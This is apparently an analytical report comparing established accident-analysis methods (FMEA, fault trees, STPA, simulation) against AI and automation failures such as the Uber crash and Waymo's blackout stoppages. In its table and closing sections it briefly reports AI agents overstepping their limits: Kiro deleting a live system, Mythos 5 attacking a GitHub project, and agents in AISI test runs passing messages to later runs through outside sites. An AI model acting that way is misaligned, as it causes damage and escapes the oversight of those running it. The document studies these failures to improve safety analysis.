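Other researchers think existing theories of accidents already explain most of what can go wrong. Bianchi, Cercas Curry and Hovy (2023), in *Artificial Intelligence Accidents Waiting to Happen?*, apply Perrow's two properties to AI, following earlier work by Maas (2018) and Chan (2021). They consider AI models complex because nobody can predict what a model will do with an unfamiliar input. Older translation programs worked in separate steps, and engineers could check the result of each step before the next one used it. A single neural network now does the whole job without those checks.

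When they wrote, coupling was still loose because few systems fed one model's output into another. They expected it to tighten, and concluded that a "normal" accident with AI was only a matter of time. Teams of agents have since made such links between models common.

Speed increases the number of mistakes even if a model is no more error-prone than a person. Suppose both get 1% of decisions wrong. A person who makes 20 decisions an hour makes one mistake every five hours on average, while a model that makes 10,000 decisions an hour makes about 100 mistakes an hour.

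Bianchi and colleagues also add two properties to Perrow's theory, which suggests they did not find it quite sufficient. The first is availability, since almost anyone can run an AI model but few organisations can build a reactor. The second is incompleteness, meaning that developers release models that are right only some of the time, whereas nobody would accept a nuclear plant that worked correctly 80% of the time. Neither property is unique to AI, as cars are widely available and doctors have long used tests with a known error rate.

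Their chart places "current AI" at a single point, although a chatbot that drafts letters is much more loosely coupled than an agent that can delete a live system. Leveson and colleagues found the same weakness in Perrow's own chart.

For a car that takes spoken commands through a language model, they recommend a screen where the user confirms each operation, which would loosen the coupling in that car. But such checks can tighten the coupling across a whole fleet. During the San Francisco blackout, Waymo's similar confirmation rule for dark traffic signals made hundreds of cars depend on the same few helpers.

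### The Uber crash of 2018

In *Learning from the Failure of Autonomous and Intelligent Systems*, Macrae (2022) looked for the organisational causes of an AI accident. On 18 March 2018, a self-driving Uber test car killed Elaine Herzberg as she pushed a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. The car was travelling at 39 mph with one operator on board.

1. The software detected Herzberg 5.6 seconds before the impact. It kept changing its classification between vehicle, bicycle and "other", and each change made the record of her earlier movement unavailable for predicting her path.
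2. With 1.2 seconds left, it identified an emergency. A function meant to prevent needless hard braking then delayed any response by one second.
3. With 0.2 seconds left, an alarm sounded. The software did not brake hard, because its designers had assumed that the operator would step in. Volvo's own emergency braking was switched off while Uber's system was driving.
4. The operator, whose phone was streaming a television show, braked 0.7 seconds after the impact.

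Macrae analysed 48 investigation reports, company documents and news articles, and classified the sources of risk as structural, organisational, technological, epistemic (to do with knowledge) and cultural. Uber had cut the number of operators per car from two to one five months before the crash. It had no dedicated safety manager for the tests, and employees who saw a danger could not stop the tests. Much the same failings could lead to an explosion at a chemical works.

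The study is biased towards finding that AI accidents have familiar causes, because Macrae deliberately drew on existing theories of accidents, including Perrow's. The study also covers only one car, so it can't show how multiple AI systems fail together. One technical detail supports the view that AI failures are new in kind. When the car's software changed its classification of an object, it discarded the record of how the object had been moving, whereas a human driver who can't decide whether a shape is a bicycle or a car still remembers which way it has been moving.

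*Toward Resilient Human-AI Collaboration* (Ahmed, Anni and Rony, 2026) reaches a similar conclusion from published research in fields such as medicine, journalism and defence. It traces failures to misplaced trust, overload, unclear responsibility and other known problems of working with machines. The paper presents no new data, but it describes how a remedy can backfire. Detailed explanations meant to help doctors judge an AI's advice can overload them, so that they accept the advice with less thought.

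### AI as normal technology

In their 2025 essay *AI as Normal Technology*, the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue more broadly that AI is comparable to electricity or the internet, which took decades to change the world. They distinguish progress in AI methods from product development, which is slower, and adoption, which is slower still. Adoption is slowest where mistakes are dangerous, because organisations have to change their routines and regulators demand evidence of safety. The delay gives people time to learn from small failures.

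They also doubt that developers can make a model safe by itself, because harm depends on context. A model can't distinguish a salesman's request for a persuasive email from a fraudster's. Much of the protection therefore has to come from the surrounding system, through familiar tools such as monitoring and limited access rights. Amazon's decision after the Kiro incident to require a second person's approval fits this advice.

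The argument about time is less convincing. According to Amazon employees, the company had let an agent change a live system without the approval normally required, so at least one company was in more of a hurry than the essay predicts. Gradual growth can also hide a problem. Waymo's confirmation rule had worked in smaller outages, so the company had little reason to expect the rule to fail with a larger fleet.

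### How each side can answer the other

People who think the risks are new can object that precedents are easy to find in hindsight, especially when a table describes each case in only one line. A fairer test would be to write down the steps of a failure first, then ask someone with no stake in the answer to search for a precedent that matches them.

Those who argue for novelty can also say that an old feedback loop needs different remedies when conditions change enough. A broker on the trading floor in 1987 could see the panic and stop selling, but nobody can step in when a failure unfolds in half a second.

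Those who doubt that these failures are new can reply that most of the successful remedies were old too. In Kohli's simulated market, slower trading and a limit on surges reduced the severe falls, much as Jacobson's rules for holding back packets ended the congestion collapses. Anyone who claims a risk is distinct should also be able to name a failure that could not have happened with people or simpler programs. Hammond and colleagues offer many plausible candidates, but the real events they cite for compounding errors include the flash crash, which happened without advanced AI.

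This reply is strong against claims about the past but weaker as a forecast. Large groups of capable agents were still rare when Hammond and colleagues wrote, so the lack of new failures on record may only reflect how few such groups had existed.

### What 499 incident reports contain

One way to look for new failures is to count the harms already reported. Li, Bickersteth and colleagues (2025), in *A Closer Look at the Existing Risks of Generative AI*, combined two public databases and kept the 499 incidents in which a system that generates text, images, audio or video was at fault. Two of the researchers classified each incident by its victims, harms and every failure that contributed to it.

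| Source of the failure | Times recorded | Most common form |
|---|---|---|
| Use | 301 | Malicious use (198) |
| Development and testing | 118 | False statements presented as fact (56) |
| Design | 112 | Problems with collecting and using data (86) |
| Release | 9 | Uses the developer had not foreseen (6) |

Their list has 14 kinds of failure, and none is an interaction between AI systems. They started from an earlier list of engineering failures and added to it when the reports required it, so they could have included interactions if they had found many. Much of the malicious use consisted of fraud, defamation and impersonation with deepfakes, which are old offences committed with better tools. On the face of it, these findings support the view that the failures are familiar ones.

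But the databases are badly suited to finding emergent failures. They define an incident as a single event, so they probably wouldn't include a gradual rise in prices, or a harm whose victims don't know that AI was involved. The researchers also selected only generative AI, which excluded most robotaxis and trading programs. Li and colleagues warn that the press may over-report sensational subjects such as deepfakes, while companies have little reason to publish faults they find in testing. Because the counts depend on what people noticed and reported, they can't be used to work out how common interaction failures are.

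### What 272 experts expected

Expert opinion can cover failures that have not happened yet. For *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026) questioned 272 experts about 24 risks in three rounds between September and November 2025. In the second and third rounds, the experts saw the group's earlier ratings and comments and could revise their own, a procedure called a Delphi study. For each risk in their field, the experts divided 100 percentage points among five levels of harm over the next five years. The highest level, "catastrophic", included more than a million deaths or a loss of more than $100 billion.

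Multi-agent risks were one of the 24, and 109 of the experts claimed expertise in them. Assuming that governments and companies take cost-effective precautions, the experts' average estimate of the probability of catastrophe was above 5% for every risk and above 10% for five. Multi-agent risks were not among those five, so their average must be between roughly 5% and 10%.

These probabilities are hard to take literally. If each of the 24 risks had a 5% chance of causing a catastrophe and the risks were independent, the chance of at least one catastrophe within five years would be 1 − 0.95²⁴, or 71%, even with precautions. Saeri and colleagues caution against combining the figures like this because the outcomes are probably correlated. They also point out that specialists often give extreme events higher probabilities than experienced forecasters do, and that people who worry about AI may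 be more willing to answer such a survey. Because a financial loss and a million deaths can both count as catastrophic, we can't tell from the figure for multi-agent risks which of them the experts had in mind.

*Expert Survey* (2025), a separate poll on research priorities, consistently ranked work on multi-agent interactions high. It scored each topic by multiplying its importance by its tractability, or how much progress researchers could expect to make. A high rank may therefore reflect how solvable a problem looks as well as how dangerous it looks.

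Neither survey included a question about whether the failures would be new. The definition given to the Delphi experts presupposed some novelty, since it included "new security vulnerabilities". But in written comments, one expert called multi-agent systems "more a catalyst of other risks than particular risk on their own", which is a claim about the conditions in which failures arise. Another feared that society would come to depend so heavily on millions of interacting agents that nobody could switch them off to find out what had gone wrong.

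## Which failures established risk methods could have found

Engineers have several established methods for finding failures before an accident. A failure passes the test of method only if a suitable method, properly applied, would have missed it. The methods differ mainly in where the analyst starts: with the parts of a system, a feared accident, the way one part controls another, or a model of the whole system in operation.

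### Failures of single parts

In failure mode and effects analysis (FMEA), an analyst lists every part of a system and all the ways each part could fail, then works out how each failure would affect the rest of the system. Many analysts also score each failure from 1 to 10 for severity, likelihood and difficulty of detection, and multiply the scores to decide what to fix first. For Cloudflare's bot detector, an analyst could have recorded that a feature file with too many entries would crash the proxy, and that nothing protected against this.

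In a related method, the hazard and operability study (HAZOP), the analyst applies prompts such as "no", "more" and "less" to each quantity in a design. An analyst who applied "more" to the number of features would have found Cloudflare's problem.

FMEA works well when one part fails at a time and the effects spread in one direction. It is much less useful when a system fails even though every part works as designed. *Understanding Emergent Behaviour within the Economic Infrastructure System-of-Systems* (Carhart, Pregnolato and Rosenberg, 2020) describes such a case on London's railways on 18 December 2019. The voltage supplied to the signalling rose for 20 seconds, and four control systems shut down to protect themselves. Signals turned red and trains stopped for an hour during the evening rush. An FMEA would have listed the backup supplies as protection against a power failure, but they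 were set to start only if the power failed, which it never did.

### Shared causes in a fault tree

In a fault tree, the analyst starts with the accident and works back to the combinations of events that could cause it. If several events must all happen, the analyst joins them with an AND gate and, if they are independent, multiplies their probabilities. If any one of them is enough, the analyst uses an OR gate and can roughly add the probabilities when they are small. An event tree runs the other way, from a first fault to its possible outcomes.

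Probabilistic risk assessment, a standard practice in the nuclear industry, combines the two to estimate how often accidents will happen. Regulators can compare the estimate with a limit. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues, 2026) cites the limit in American aviation, where failures that would prevent a safe flight and landing may happen no more than once in a billion flight hours.

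Nobody can confirm such a figure by waiting for accidents, so analysts have to calculate it by multiplying larger probabilities. Its accuracy depends heavily on whether the events are independent. Suppose a company runs three checks on every software change, and each check misses one bad change in 100. If the misses are independent, the probability that all three miss the same bad change is 0.01³, or one in a million.

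Now suppose that a tenth of each check's misses have a cause that defeats all three, such as test data that lack the one case that would reveal the fault. The probability that all three miss a bad change is then

0.1 × 0.01 + (0.9 × 0.01)³ ≈ 0.001,

or about one in 1,000. Almost all of this comes from the shared cause, 0.1 × 0.01, since three separate misses coincide less than once in a million. A fourth check with the same weakness would hardly help. Reducing the shared part from a tenth to a hundredth would cut the risk to about one in 10,000.

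Engineers call the fraction of failures that share a cause the beta factor, and it is easy to underestimate. Carhart and colleagues report that the road tunnel between Detroit and Windsor lost power in the North American blackout of 2003 even though it had four separate feeds. Companies found that backup computers they had thought independent were in the blackout area too.

The beta factor, the fraction of failures that have a shared cause, could be very high for copies of one AI model that check one another, because they miss mostly the same faults. Engineers can measure it by giving the copies the same few thousand test cases and counting the faults that all of them miss. The result holds only for that kind of task, and a new version of the model would need a new measurement.

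Feedback loops are harder to represent in a fault tree, because its branches run from causes to effects and an event cannot be its own cause. An analyst could add "retry storm" to the tree as a single event, but would already have to know that one could happen and would need another method to estimate its probability.

### The San Francisco blackout as a control loop

Leveson's control-based method, system-theoretic process analysis (STPA), deals with loops directly. It is based on the accident model STAMP, in which accidents result from inadequate control as well as from broken parts. The controller may be a program, a person or a regulator. The analyst diagrams who controls what and what information comes back, then considers how each command could cause harm. The controller may fail to give the command, give it when it is unsafe, give it too early or too late, or let it apply for too long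 or too short a time.

For a Waymo car at a junction where the signals are out, the loop is as follows:

1. Road to car: the cameras show dark signals.
2. Car to helper: the car sends images and asks for confirmation that it can go.
3. Helper to car: the helper answers.
4. Car to road: the car crosses or stays where it is.
5. Road to car: other traffic reacts, which changes what this car and the cars behind it see.

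The analyst now takes the helper's confirmation and goes through the ways it could cause harm:

| Problem with the confirmation | Possible result |
|---|---|
| It never comes | The car stays at the junction |
| It comes when crossing is unsafe | The car drives into the path of other traffic |
| It comes late | The car blocks the junction while it waits, and the answer is based on an old picture |
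| It applies for too long | The car crosses after the traffic has changed |

An analyst could identify a helper's late answer as a problem without imagining a blackout. It creates two hazards, because the car has to wait and the answer may be out of date when it arrives. In *Safer Complex Systems*, McDermid, Burton and colleagues (2021) suggest the name "timing" for failures like the second, in which a decision was safe according to the system's information but is no longer safe when the system acts on it. Waymo's cars can reject a helper's advice, which gives some protection against an outdated answer but none against the wait.

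The analyst next asks why an answer might be late. A poor connection could delay the answer to one car. But the helpers serve the whole fleet, so an answer will also be late if many other cars are asking for help. A power cut is then an obvious danger, because it gives many cars the same reason to ask.

The analyst can write a requirement from this, for example that no request may wait more than 30 seconds for a helper. In the invented example from the robotaxi section, 40 helpers cleared 80 requests a minute, so a new request waits 30 seconds when 40 others are ahead of it. If 100 requests arrive each minute, the queue reaches that length after two minutes. Someone at the company therefore needs to see the queue's length and have a way to shorten it, such as calling cars in. STPA treats the lack of such information as a flaw in its own right. Waymo added an automatic alert for surges in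 requests only after the blackout.

The numbers come from queue arithmetic because STPA gives no probabilities. The result also depends on what the analyst includes in the diagram. If it shows only one car and one helper, a late answer looks minor. According to a study cited by Carhart and colleagues, which applied STAMP to the road system in Queensland, Australia, the method concentrates more on feedback between levels of control than within a level. A stopped robotaxi that blocks another robotaxi is feedback within a level, so an analyst could easily leave out step 5.

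### Simulations and stress tests

In an agent-based simulation, researchers give each participant rules and let the participants interact over time. These interactions can produce feedback loops that nobody specified, just as they produced flash crashes in Aldrich and colleagues' simulated market. Reid and colleagues consider simulation the most important way to test groups of AI agents before release, because an agent's behaviour depends on everything it has read and done so far. They recommend putting the real agents in a simulated environment, since even rewording an agent's instructions can change its behaviour.

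Rare failures are easy to miss. A failure that occurs in one run out of 1,000 has about a 90% chance (0.999¹⁰⁰) of not appearing in 100 runs. Reid and colleagues therefore advise testers to cause trouble on purpose, for example by cutting communication, giving agents contradictory goals or adding an agent that malfunctions.

They also suggest multiplying the failure rate in a simulation by a safety factor. If 1% of simulated runs fail and the factor is five, the organisation should plan for 5%. This is sensible when the simulation contains the right mechanism but gets its strength wrong. It doesn't help when the simulation omits the loop that causes the failure, because the simulated rate of that failure is then zero, and multiplying it by five still gives zero.

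A stress test applies a severe load or loss to a system, or to a model of it, to find out whether the system copes. Financial regulators, for example, calculate whether banks would survive a recession. To find a metastable failure, engineers also have to remove the load and check whether the system recovers.

Testing banks separately can miss how their reactions affect one another. Suppose ten banks can each absorb a 10% fall in bond prices, and all pass a regulator's test against a fall of 8%. If an actual fall of 8% makes them all sell bonds, and their sales push prices down by another four percentage points, the total fall is 12% and all ten fail. Some central banks now include such sales in their tests.

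### Applying the methods to the cases

The table lists a verdict on the method best suited to each failure. "Data nobody had" means no single company or authority had the necessary information at the time.

| Failure | Verdict | Method and what it needed |
|---|---|---|
| Cruise control that amplifies braking | Could have found | String stability analysis, with data from one car following another |
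| Shortcuts overloaded by navigation apps | Only with data nobody had | Traffic simulation, with records of drivers' routes with and without apps |
| AWS's overload after the database returned | Could have found | Stress test in which all the leases expire |
| Cloudflare's oversized file | Could have found | FMEA or HAZOP |
| Flash crash of 2010 | Could have found the danger, but its size only with data nobody had | Simulation of the 9% rule among traders who hold small positions |
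| Robotaxis in San Francisco | Could have found | STPA and queue arithmetic, applied to the whole fleet |
| Robotaxis in Wuhan | Could have found, if the cause was a lost connection | Fault tree with the connection as a shared cause |
| Pricing programs that keep prices high | Only with data nobody had | Simulation with all the competitors' programs |
| Investors who share a model | Only with data nobody had | Stress test, with the correlation between real AI investors |
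| Letter bias in groups of agents | Could have found | Simulation of the group |
| Kiro's deletion of a live system | Could have found | FMEA or STPA of what the agent had permission to do |
| Mythos 5's attack on a GitHub project | Could have found | Long simulated tasks in which the agent could attack outsiders |
| Messages between AISI's separate test runs | Would probably have missed | Tests of one run at a time leave out the link between runs |

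Hindsight makes the methods look better than they are, because anyone who knows what happened also knows which loop to draw. Researchers could test the methods more fairly by giving analysts the design documents from before an accident without telling them what happened.

Most of the failures that established risk methods could have found are poor evidence against those methods, because nobody had applied the methods to the right system. For instance, AWS's large-scale tests had not covered this recovery.

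The explosion at the Buncefield oil depot, north of London, in December 2005 is a harder case, because the operators had carried out a hazard analysis. Two devices meant to stop a tank from overfilling failed. Petrol overflowed and formed a vapour cloud, which exploded. One device needed a padlock to hold a lever in the right position, but the supplier had not made this clear to the people who installed and maintained it. According to Carhart and colleagues, the safety reports did not cover an accident of this kind.

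Researchers concluded that the methods in use at the time of the Buncefield accident had not worked, but also that the operators could have foreseen it by paying more attention to warning signs and to accidents elsewhere. On that evidence, the accident reflects poor application of hazard analysis more than a failure of the method, since the missing information was available.

In the cases that needed unavailable data, some gaps would be easier to fill than others. Collecting all the sellers' pricing programs would require a new legal power but no new method. The correlation between AI investors is harder to measure, because that can't be done in a real market until many of them trade there.

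The messages between AISI's test runs are the strongest candidate for a failure that established risk methods could not have found. An STPA analyst who included the internet in the system diagram as a shared store might have noticed that one agent could leave something there for the next. But an agent with open access can write to a huge number of sites, and no analyst could list everything a later agent might find and follow. AISI could still have prevented the problem without foreseeing it, by blocking the agents from writing to outside sites.

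### A British review of eight infrastructure failures

Carhart and colleagues wrote their review for the National Infrastructure Commission, which advised the British government. From a list of 16 events, they chose eight that showed signs of emergent failure: a tunnel fire in Baltimore, the 2003 blackout, Buncefield, the 2007 floods in Gloucestershire, Hurricane Sandy, Storm Desmond, and two electrical disturbances in Britain in 2019. They did not attribute any of the eight to AI.

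One of the electrical disturbances is a closer precedent for the robotaxi stoppages than an overloaded telephone exchange. On 9 August 2019, after a lightning strike, two power stations cut their output and the frequency of the national grid fell from 50 to 48.8 hertz. When the frequency dropped below 49 hertz, protective software shut down 29 trains within a fifth of a second. Drivers could restart seven, but the other 22 had a newer version of the software and needed a technician. All customers had electricity again within 45 minutes, but rail disruption lasted into the next day. As in San Francisco, many vehicles followed the same cautious rule and then depended on a few people.

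During the Hurricane Sandy emergency, sensible local decisions made the wider problem worse. Operators of some gas-fired power stations near New York expected trouble with their gas supply and switched to liquid fuel. They then struggled to get enough and added to a shortage that also affected emergency vehicles.

The review makes four criticisms of the methods in common use:

- Analysts divide a system into parts and study them separately.
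- They follow chains of cause and effect and tend to ignore feedback.
- They concentrate on the site of the failure and leave out regulation and economic pressure.
- They recommend fixes for the last accident, which may not help with the next one.

These criticisms apply well to FMEA and fault trees. They are less fair to simulation, which engineers already use to study how infrastructures depend on one another. The review itself cites a survey of 162 papers that found 40 ways to model such dependencies.

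Carhart and colleagues recommend adding three methods to the usual ones: AcciMap, the functional resonance accident model (FRAM) and STAMP. AcciMap charts the decisions behind an accident, from government down to the people on site. FRAM traces how ordinary variations in several tasks can combine into a large one. Investigators have used AcciMap and STAMP on many accidents, including outbreaks of disease from contaminated water, but mostly after the event. FRAM has had little use in industry, and one group that tried it on aerospace accidents found it "cumbersome".

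The review did not apply the three methods to its eight cases, so it does not establish that those methods would have worked better than the usual ones. The cases were also chosen for their emergent features, so they cannot show how often the usual methods fail.

### New methods for complex systems and AI

*Safer Complex Systems* presents a framework commissioned by Engineering X, an international programme founded by the Royal Academy of Engineering and Lloyd's Register Foundation. The framework links the causes of complexity to its consequences and then to failures of the whole system. It also covers precautions during design and during operation, and factors that make complexity harder to manage. Users are meant to consider each of these at the levels of regulation, management and technical work.

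McDermid and colleagues count the Boeing 737 MAX crashes as systemic failures because the danger came from the aircraft and its pilots together. They think a simulation in which pilots had to respond to faults might have revealed that danger. They exclude accidents caused by a single bad part, such as a badly made brake that seizes and bursts a tyre on landing.

The programme tried the framework in two online workshops with 131 participants from 20 countries, who found it broadly helpful. McDermid and colleagues also used it to describe past accidents, including the Uber crash in Tempe. But they call it descriptive, meaning engineers can use it to sort the causes of an accident but not yet to predict one. A useful next step would be a standard list of systemic failures, such as "timing", that analysts could work through as they do the prompts in HAZOP.

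Darius and colleagues developed Agentology, a notation for drawing interacting AI systems. Its structure diagrams have different symbols for people, software that always responds in the same way and software that does not. Its process diagrams show the order of events, with dashed arrows for feedback that strengthens or weakens an earlier step. One type of line is for agents that influence each other by changing their surroundings, as robotaxis do when they block a street. That line would help an analyst remember step 5 of the control loop.

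However, the diagrams do not show how strong a loop is, so analysts can't tell from them whether it will grow out of control. Darius and colleagues demonstrated the notation only on two invented scenarios, an electricity grid and a welfare system.

Flehmig, Lundteigen and Yin (2025), in *The Missing Variable*, propose a change to the standard description of risk, which lists each accident scenario s with its likelihood f and its consequences c. They add a variable for "socio-technical alignment" (STA), or how well the AI, its operators and the organisation work together:

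R = STA × {⟨s, f, c⟩ for every scenario}.

STA can take any value above 0, up to 2. A value of 1 leaves the risk unchanged, a lower value reduces it and a higher value increases it.

Flehmig and colleagues give the example of a system for refuelling ships with liquid hydrogen. An AI system predicts whether leaking gas will reach a flammable concentration within 200 seconds, so that operators can act before an automatic shutdown. An improved design adds one program to monitor the AI and another to check the AI's input. In a standard assessment, both additions reduce the risk. Flehmig and colleagues point out that the additions could increase it if operators do not understand the new warnings or have no training in handling conflicting advice.

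The warning is sound, but the variable does little to address it. If the formula is read as ordinary multiplication, poor alignment can at most double the risk, whereas the shared cause in the fault tree made a failure about 1,000 times as likely. A single number also doesn't show which interaction needs fixing. An analyst could instead add "operator ignores the warning" as an event and estimate its probability. Flehmig and colleagues accept that the standard equation can include such influences indirectly, though they think analysts may then overlook them. They compared the two designs qualitatively and say this was not enough to validate the variable.

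In more practical advice from the Gradient Institute, Reid and colleagues recommend testing a group of agents in four stages: simple simulations, realistic but isolated trials, a small pilot with extra supervision, and full use with monitoring. If the results of one stage do not fit those of the stage before, the organisation should find out why before it continues. They warn that the extra supervision in a pilot can hide problems that appear when people supervise less closely.

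A small pilot can also miss problems that appear at larger scale, such as the one with Waymo's confirmation rule, so each large increase in the number of agents calls for a new stress test. The institute offers its techniques as guidance for organisations to adapt, and its report does not describe trying them on a company's working agents.

Ziosi and colleagues list unsolved problems in managing the risks of the most capable general-purpose AI. They sort the problems into three groups: those where researchers have not agreed on an answer, those where AI fits badly with established methods, and those where organisations do not follow practices that are already widely accepted. They identify who is best placed to work on each problem but deliberately propose no solutions, so the list contains no method to test.

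Complex interactions are in the group that fits badly with established methods. The paper's review of techniques for finding sources of risk includes FMEA, HAZOP and other forms of structured brainstorming, but not STPA, so some of the poor fit may come from the choice of methods. The paper's observation that most tests examine one model in isolation is harder to answer. It also lists predicting real-world effects when many agents interact as a problem on which researchers have no consensus.

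It also describes the danger of judging a new model only by how much risk it adds to what is already available. Suppose each new model adds 10% to the risk from the one before, and every developer considers 10% acceptable. After ten models, the risk is about 2.6 times what it was at the start (1.1¹⁰), although no developer has exceeded the 10% limit.
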